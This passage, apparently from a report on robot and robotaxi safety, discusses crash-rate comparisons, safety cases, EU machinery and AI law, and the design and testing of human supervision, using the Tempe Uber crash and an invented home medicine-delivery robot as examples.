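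| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for all vehicles, and separately for the newest models | 92% fewer injury claims than all vehicles; 90% fewer than the newest |

Robotaxi companies had to report minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 crash reports from all the companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They kept 159, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their judgments were subjective, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage, but including the doubtful cases raised Waymo's crash rate.

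The estimated safety benefit depends heavily on the human crash rate used as the baseline. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put that rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Correcting for unreported injuries would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's weighting is reasonable because driving downtown is riskier for anyone, but it makes the result depend on a model by the company's own researchers. The reduction in San Francisco is 90% by Waymo's calculation and 76% by the institute's. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers in both calculations, so that finding is more reliable than either estimate of the size of the reduction.

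Another common mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

Empty cars bias the comparison in the other direction. Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the institute's sample, 31 had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Some results are also useless because they rest on too few crashes. The institute's preprint puts Waymo's crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes. The three collisions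 with cyclists are compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates, so Jang compared the types of crash instead, using a language model to classify reports from all operators. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and crashes involving no other vehicle also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. A company's cars could have this favourable mix of crash types and still crash too often.

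The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is the right baseline for deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm on today's roads, but it is a low standard for engineers to aim for. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than humans' does not make a car "safe". Before release, Waymo also tests its software against a sober driver who is watching the danger. The home-care company would also have to choose what to compare its robot with. Carers give wrong doses too, and probably record few of their minor mistakes, while a robot can log every delivery. Comparing the robot's log with the carers' incident book would therefore make the robot look worse than it is.

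### One claim in a safety case

Waymo uses internal approval rules and a safety case to decide whether a new software version is ready for the road. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. The decision does not rely on crash statistics, which serve later as a check on the argument.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to diagram such an argument. The diagram divides the main claim into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and it records the context and assumptions. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the main claim should identify the software version, the tasks, the operating domain and the acceptable risk.

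One claim for the medicine robot might be: "With software version 3, in single-floor flats with a working network link, the robot seriously harms a resident through a wrong or repeated dose less than once in a million deliveries." The argument is that such harm requires a failure in at least one of four steps. The evidence in this table is invented.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
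|---|---|---|
| The program unlocks the drawer only if it believes the packet is this resident's, is due and has not been given before | Formal verification of the program | Whether those beliefs are true |
| The robot identifies the packet and the time correctly | 300,000 scans of packet labels without a misreading; simulated deliveries with lost connections and wrong clocks | Kinds of damage to labels that nobody thought of |
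| Only the resident can open the unlocked drawer | 600 staged attempts by relatives and other volunteers, all unsuccessful | What happens to the tablet afterwards |
| The packet contains the right tablets | The pharmacy's service data: one wrong packet in 20,000 | Errors that nobody discovered |

The scanner evidence seems too weak on its own, because by the shortcut, 300,000 clean scans show only that misreadings are rarer than 1 in 100,000. But a misreading puts the wrong packet in the resident's hands only if a nurse has also loaded the wrong one. If nurses do that once in 1,000 deliveries and the two mistakes are independent, both happen in fewer than 1 in 100 million deliveries. They may not be independent, because two similar labels could confuse both the nurse and the scanner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for such shared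 causes.

The pharmacy is the weakest part of the system. If one in ten wrong packets would do serious harm, the rate of serious harm is 1 in 200,000 deliveries, five times the limit in the claim, even if the robot has no faults. At that rate, the fleet would seriously harm someone about every 250 days. A carer might have noticed that the tablet was the wrong colour, but the robot scans only the label. More testing of the robot would not reduce the pharmacy's errors. A second check at the pharmacy that catches nine errors in ten would bring the rate down to 1 in 2 million, which is half the limit and leaves the other half for all other causes of harm.

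A safety case can also go out of date, because the old proof may no longer apply after a software update. Yan and colleagues built tools that turn requirements written in structured English into mathematical checks, run them and insert the results into the safety case. One of their examples is a mail delivery robot. The tools check a model of the software, so someone still has to show that the code matches the model.

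The main objection to safety cases is that their writers usually want the machine to be approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. The medicine robot's case rests on a similar assumption, that the four steps cover every route to a wrong dose. The company should pay someone outside the project to look for routes that the steps miss.

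### When cutting the power is dangerous

An emergency stop usually cuts power to the motors. The medicine robot then stands still on its wheels, but a humanoid falls, because it stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 = 470 joules of energy. A 40 kg medicine robot moving at half a metre a second has 5 joules of kinetic energy. The person most likely to be under a falling humanoid is a resident who was holding its arm for support.

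It would be safer for the humanoid to sit or kneel before the power goes off, but this requires some remaining charge, working motors and working balance software when something has already failed. A conventional emergency stop is dependable because it needs none of these. Designers therefore have to add backups or keep people far enough away that the robot can't fall on them, which is hardly possible in a bedroom.

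ISO has no finished standard for this problem. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the installations that use them. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, is the closest match for the medicine robot. ISO has been revising it to include other service robots, so a buyer should check which edition a certificate refers to.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that can fall over when they lose power, including two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing machines. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, said at a conference that experts defined the group by its stability because they could not agree on what counts as a humanoid. ZDNet Korea reported that the project was approved in May 2025 and that the standard should be published around May 2028. In *Humanoid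 Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to leave their safety cages before then, within 18 months of October 2026. Because the standard is for industrial robots, it will not directly cover a humanoid carer in a private home.

Research on humanoid safety is also uneven. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Researchers paid less attention to cybersecurity, standards, and social and ethical questions. A company considering a humanoid carer will therefore find less published work on securing its cameras against intruders, or on what residents come to believe about it, than on preventing collisions, although the number of papers on a subject does not show how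 well researchers understand it.

### Approval in the European Union

In the European Union, manufacturers can sell most machines without a licence or an outside assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, the manufacturer assesses the risks, makes the machine meet the essential health and safety requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Cars and other road vehicles come under separate approval rules, and a robot with a medical purpose may also have to comply with medical device law.

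An independent body has to take part if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function. If the medicine robot uses a neural network to recognise people and trigger the brakes, it may well qualify. If a laser scanner with conventional software triggers the brakes and the network only plans the path, it probably does not. Keeping the safety functions separate from the learned model can simplify approval as well as protect residents. It is unclear whether the wording covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale, so the manufacturer should raise the question with an assessor early. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* notes that the regulation's definition of machinery includes software that works as a safety component, so a firm that sells only the braking software may have duties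 too.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed a second set of requirements on the same systems. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed most of this overlap by moving machinery to a different section of the Act's first annex. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that only a few provisions of the Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines.

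The European Commission must bring the requirements back under the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight (Article 14), accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, concludes that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment. How much the change simplifies the process will depend on what the Commission puts in the delegated acts.

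A manufacturer that launches a robot in spring 2027 must therefore meet the Machinery Regulation in full, more than a year before the detailed AI requirements have to apply. Until the Commission has recognised standards for AI in machinery, the manufacturer can follow those recognised under the AI Act, and authorities will then presume that the robot meets the corresponding requirements. If neither set of standards exists, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

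The Machinery Regulation sets no maximum rate of harm, so the home-care company cannot tell from a CE mark whether the robot meets its limit of one serious harm in a million deliveries. The technical file might contain this information, but the manufacturer keeps it for the authorities and need not show it to customers. The company should use the purchase contract to require access to the safety case, including its assumptions and every later revision.

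## Designing human supervision that works

Even after approval, each medicine robot stops about twelve times a day to ask a supervisor what to do. The company can promise families that a person will step in, but whether this protects anyone depends on how the company designs the supervisor's job.

### What a supervisor needs

Suppose a delivery robot stops outside a bedroom because its software cannot classify something on the floor. The supervisor needs a clear, current picture and information about what the robot was trying to do and what it will do after each possible reply. He needs time to study the picture before the delay does harm. He needs enough training and rest to tell a dropped blanket from a resident who has fallen. He needs the authority to cancel the delivery and send a carer without asking a manager whose bonus depends on completed deliveries. He also needs the motivation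 to look properly at what may be the hundredth request of his shift.

More of one cannot replace another. A sharper picture does not help a supervisor who has no power to send a carer.

Motivation is the easiest of these to overlook. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. New software let them choose which conversations to review and share cases with colleagues. Both features helped, but the tutors still doubted their influence. They had some reason to, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study is a poor guide to how people handle urgent requests, because it was small and the tutors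 were reading old conversations, but the home-care company could still tell supervisors what happened to the resident after each reply.

### Vigilance, over-reliance and lost skill

People are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. In two-hour sessions, they missed double steps more often after the first half hour.

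Reliable machines add another problem, automation complacency, in which people check a system too little because it rarely fails. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. If one request in 1,000 hides a fallen resident, a supervisor who answers 100 requests a shift will meet such a case about once in ten shifts, after approving hundreds of requests that involved only a blanket.

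People also lose skills they don't use. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while depriving them of practice on the easy ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' control of the aircraft was only a little rusty, but many had trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of their position without the map display. A supervisor who has not visited a resident in a year may forget what a confused person looks like, so the company could have supervisors spend a few days each month working as carers.

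### How long drivers take to take over

Researchers who measure how quickly people resume control have most often studied drivers. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator, often with something to read, while the automation drives. An alarm then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure the time until the volunteer steers, brakes or switches the automation off.

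In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control from automation at 70 miles an hour. There was no emergency, so the drivers could take as long as they liked. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

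In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle to take over from an automated car. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found a mean take-over time of 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away, and less time if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

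The mean response time is a poor basis for design, because the drivers who respond slowly are the ones who crash. It also measures the first response, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the situation. Most participants knew that an alarm would come at some point, but a driver on the fortieth uneventful commute is less likely to expect one. The results are also of limited use when the machine does not detect its own failure and so gives no useful warning.

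### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with an experimental driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

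The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
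| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path; steering round her was no longer possible; suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
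| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off when Vasquez took the wheel | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no movement to extrapolate from. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it tracked that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

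Uber had also limited how the car could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software waited a second in case the alarm was false, without alerting the driver. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the collision less severe.

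Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the radars might interfere with each other and the two systems might send conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, supported the result. The standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

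This left Vasquez as the main protection against a collision. She looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on a second phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash.

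Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and could also watch the road. Uber removed this person so that it could run more cars, and gave the recording task to the driver. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving group had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager.

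The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge, negligent homicide. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019), who reviewed the case because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber, found no basis for charging the company. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. NHPR quotes a prosecutor who said she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Critics call someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system.

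Vasquez ignored a clear rule, but people do her job poorly even when they follow the rules. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber could have taken most of these precautions before the crash.

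### Staffing the medicine robot's centre

The medicine robots call their supervisors, who therefore do not have to watch an uneventful road. The supervisors' main risk is having too little time. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, and each takes three minutes to handle. That is five hours of work every hour, so five supervisors could keep up only if they never paused.

Researchers in human-robot interaction call the largest number of machines that one person can look after the "fan-out". To calculate it, they divide the time a machine runs unattended by the time it needs attention, and add 1. In two hours, a medicine robot runs unattended for 117 minutes and needs attention for three:

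fan-out = 117 / 3 + 1 = 40

While one robot runs unattended, the supervisor can help 39 others. But 40 is a theoretical maximum, because requests do not arrive exactly three minutes apart. Planners commonly keep supervisors busy for no more than 70% of their time. Dividing the minimum of five supervisors by 0.7 gives 7.1, so the centre needs eight, or one for every 25 robots.

The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, shows how much the extra people help. The figures below assume that requests arrive at random, vary in length with an average of three minutes, and go to whichever supervisor is free.

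| Supervisors | Time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | Nearly all | Grows as a backlog builds up |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 29 seconds |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 10 seconds |

The company should not give each supervisor a fixed group of 25 robots, because a robot's request would then have to wait for its assigned supervisor even if seven others were free. The average wait would rise from ten seconds to about four or five minutes.

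The averages also assume that robots get into difficulty independently. If a network outage makes 50 robots call at once, eight free supervisors can answer 48 of them in six rounds of three minutes, so the last two robots wait 18 minutes. New requests meanwhile occupy the equivalent of five supervisors, which leaves three to work through 150 minutes of extra calls, so the centre needs about 50 minutes to recover. Mealtimes could cause a smaller version of the same problem every day. If requests double for an hour while residents take their morning doses, eight supervisors end that hour with a backlog of two hours of work.

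The company could stagger the doses, put urgent medicines at the front of the queue, and have robots reconnect automatically after an outage. It could also let a supervisor release all 50 robots with one command, but a mistaken command would then affect 50 homes.

Breaks further raise the number of staff needed. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, whose reply Markey's office published with Aurora's, gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch. They work 6 hours 55 minutes of a shift of 8 hours 15 minutes. With that schedule, the home-care company would need ten people on each shift to keep eight desks occupied.

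With eight supervisors on duty day and night, 800 doses a day take 14.4 minutes of staff time each. A carer might need little more than that to bring the tablet in person, and would also see the resident. The company would therefore gain more by preventing requests for help than by giving each supervisor more robots. If each robot requested help every four hours instead of every two, four supervisors would be enough.

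### Remote help for robotaxis

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. According to the website Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The site presents the Waymo figures as proof that the cars do most of the driving themselves.

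The ratio does not show how often the cars need help, because the agents could be idle or overworked. But Waymo's other figures imply that the average ride received at most about 1.8 minutes of human help, because its cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 705,600 minutes a week. The true figure may be far lower, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

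May Mobility replied that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. This is partly true, since one company may count every approval as an intervention while another counts only changes of route. The companies could solve this problem by publishing their definitions with the numbers. Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 to about 6%, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of sessions changed.

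In remote assistance, staff usually advise the car. When a Motional car meets a blocked pick-up area, it stops, sends staff a description of the situation, and proposes a plan. They can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes. The car then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if its software assesses it as safe. Waymo's arrangement is similar, but a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can also move a stopped car, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

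All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But in a case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The combined checkers for learned models have the same weakness, because a second check helps only if it catches what the first one missed. A car that requests remote help because it cannot interpret a scene may also be unable to detect a wrong answer.

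Markey's investigation also covered communication delays. Waymo's average one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its staff in the Philippines. The Philippine staff make up half its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Motional's cars took 300 milliseconds to send information to its staff. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice. A delay of 250 milliseconds matters little if the car is standing still and checks the road again before it moves, but a car under remote control at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

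Senator Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate the autonomous vehicle industry, accusing it of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The home-care company should be more open. Its contracts with families could state how often robots call for help, how long they wait for an answer, and what they do if nobody responds.

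### A supervisor inside the home

Motional's remote staff can see the road around a car but not its passengers, whereas a supervisor of a home robot has to look into someone's home. A liability lawyer's article on Mondaq describes NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. According to the article, NEO is about 60–70% autonomous, and an operator in California does the rest using a virtual-reality headset and can see into the buyer's home.

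The article does not explain what the percentages measure. If they are shares of working time, an operator controls each robot for 30–40% of that time, so one operator could serve at most about three robots.

| Service | Machines per person on duty | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43, counting the whole fleet | Mostly gives advice |
| Medicine robot | 25 | Answers requests |
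| Chinese robotaxis under the earlier rule | About 3 | Watches over the cars |
| NEO, if the percentages refer to working time | 2 or 3 | Operates the robot |

An operator who moves a robot's arm can also hurt someone directly. At half a metre a second, the arm travels 15 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the limits on speed and force have to be built into the robot.

A buyer's consent to being watched does not cover visitors, such as a grandchild. The supplier could let anyone in the room end a session, keep the robot out of the bathroom, and record which operator was connected and when, in addition to the consent and connection notice proposed for the medicine robot. A resident who refuses to be watched loses every function that needs an operator, so the seller should tell buyers which functions those are before they sign.

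### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults
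- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but they omit motivation and do not explicitly mention time. The requirements of Article 14 are due to apply to robots and other machinery through delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation.

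In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems appear safe and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to human operators. He proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that the planned oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead.

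Green wrote about government decisions, such as whether to detain a defendant, where an official may never learn whether the algorithm was right. A supervisor who sees a resident on the floor has an easier task. Article 14 is better than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it makes the provider design for oversight. But being aware of automation bias does not eliminate it, and the article sets no test of whether oversight works. Under Green's proposal, Uber would have had to show that a lone driver could stay attentive for a whole shift before removing the second employee.

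### Making oversight effective and testing it

Some recent proposals reduce what people have to do while the machine is working. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long. The paper therefore recommends setting in advance the rules and conditions for calling a person, then inspecting the records and revising the rules. The medicine robot already follows such a rule when it alerts the nurse after an urgent refusal, and a nurse could review a sample of refusals every week to improve the rule. The proposal is philosophical and concerns software agents, and it still depends on supervisors responding well when called.

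In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker applied signal detection theory to the question of how to tell whether supervisors respond well. The theory treats a person's ability to distinguish faults from normal cases separately from their general tendency to raise the alarm.

The company could use this idea in drills, with recorded requests that look real but control no robot. Suppose three supervisors each answer 500 of these requests, 100 of which contain a hidden danger, such as a refusal that the software has labelled as an interruption.

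| Supervisor | Dangerous requests stopped (of 100) | Harmless requests stopped (of 400) | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 20 | 94% |
| Ben | 90 | 200 | 58% |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Ana can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Ben catches as many dangers as Ana, but he also blocks half of the harmless deliveries. Carl approves everything and still gives the correct reply 80% of the time, so the company should never judge supervisors by that percentage alone. If only one real request in 100 were dangerous, he would be right 99% of the time.

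Drills with so many dangers make people more alert than they would be on an ordinary night. The company should therefore also run one unannounced drill during each supervisor's shift. With eight supervisors on each of three daily shifts, this produces about 720 results a month, enough to compare night with day and the first hour of a shift with the last.

Management has to decide beforehand what it will do if the results are poor. The fleet makes 2,400 requests a day. If one in 100 is dangerous and supervisors catch only 60% of those, nearly ten dangerous requests a day get through. More training might help, but the company should first ask why the robots are proposing 24 dangerous actions a day, and should suspend the functions responsible until it has fixed them.

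## Recording, investigating and correcting failures in use

Some failures will appear only once the medicine robots work in people's homes. When a resident misses a dose, the company needs a record that shows whether the cause was the microphone, the software, a supervisor or the resident's own decision, because each calls for a different correction.

### What a recorder has to keep

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs to know what the sensors measured, how the software interpreted the measurements, which options it compared, and which one it chose. The record must also identify the software version and include everything a person did, as well as the exact question and picture that a supervisor received. All entries need times from the same clock. If the robot's clock runs 40 seconds behind the remote centre's, the robot may appear to have acted before the supervisor replied.

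Many cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data such as speed and braking when it detects a crash. These data were enough for cars with human drivers, because investigators could ask the driver why they acted as they did. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace how the software's classification of Elaine Herzberg changed only because the test car kept much fuller logs. A recorder triggered by a crash would also never capture a missed dose of medication, which causes no jolt.

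In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller recorder for robots, modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard. Its black box is a device or software module that securely records sensor data, motor commands and control decisions, so that investigators can examine near misses as well as accidents. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that robots with an ethical governor also record the governor's internal states, to show why it permitted or blocked an action.

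Recording a machine's reasons works well for programs with explicit beliefs and rules. A learned robot model has no readable reasons to record, and any explanation it writes may not match what determined its output. The recorder can instead save the pictures, the prompt and the output, so that engineers can run the model again and change one detail at a time. This requires the same version of the model, so the company has to keep every version it has used.

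### One missed dose, minute by minute

In this invented log, a resident's heart tablet is due at 20:00, and the prescriber has marked it as urgent.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 19:56 | Software version 3.1; battery 71%; robot leaves its charger with the tablet |
| 19:58 | Scanner detects an object in the hallway; software: "walking frame" (90%); options: pass on the left, wait, request help; robot passes on the left |
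| 20:00 | Camera detects one person in bed; robot offers the dose |
| 20:01 | Microphone picks up 1.8 seconds of speech; software: "no clear answer" (62%), "refusal" (38%) |
| 20:02 | Options: end the delivery, repeat the offer, request help; robot requests help |
| 20:03 | Remote centre displays the outline of a person lying down and the question "Is the resident asleep?" |
| 20:05 | Supervisor 6 replies "Yes" |
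| 20:06 | Robot keeps the drawer locked and schedules another offer for 20:30 |
| 20:30 | Robot repeats the offer; microphone picks up no speech |
| 21:00 | Time limit for the dose passes; robot alerts the duty nurse |

The resident later says she told the robot "not tonight" at eight o'clock. The nurse should have received an alert within a minute but received it an hour late.

The entry for 20:01 shows that the failure occurred because the robot's question to the supervisor left out that the resident had spoken. The microphone had worked, and the software had detected a possible refusal. The company can correct this by sending the audio with the question, or by alerting the nurse whenever a resident may have refused an urgent dose.

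Without that entry, the rest of the log would fit at least three explanations, each with a different fix. If the microphone missed her voice, the company would need a better microphone. If the software misinterpreted what she said, it would need better speech recognition. If the software recognised the refusal but the planner failed to act on it, the planner would need correcting. The only apparent mistake would be Supervisor 6's "Yes", so the company would probably retrain the supervisor, even though that was a reasonable answer to the question on the screen.

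### Transparency for different audiences

An engineer can use this log, but the resident needs a simpler explanation of why the robot left. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore sets separate requirements for different audiences. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the draft standard, treats transparency as measurable and testable, and distinguishes five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

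IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes a draft with five levels of transparency for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent. For users, level 1 is a manual with examples of how the machine behaves, and level 2 is interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask the machine why it has just done something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the machine explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. For investigators, the higher levels require a better record of the machine's decisions.

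A robot can therefore do well for one audience and badly for another. The table gives an example of what each audience might ask about the medicine robot.

| Audience | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | "Why did you go away?" | "I was told that you were asleep." |
| Visitor | Is it recording me? | A light on the robot and a notice at the door |
| Certification agency | Does the drawer stay shut after a refusal? | The design, the proof and the test results |
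| Investigator | What did the software believe at 20:01? | The log |
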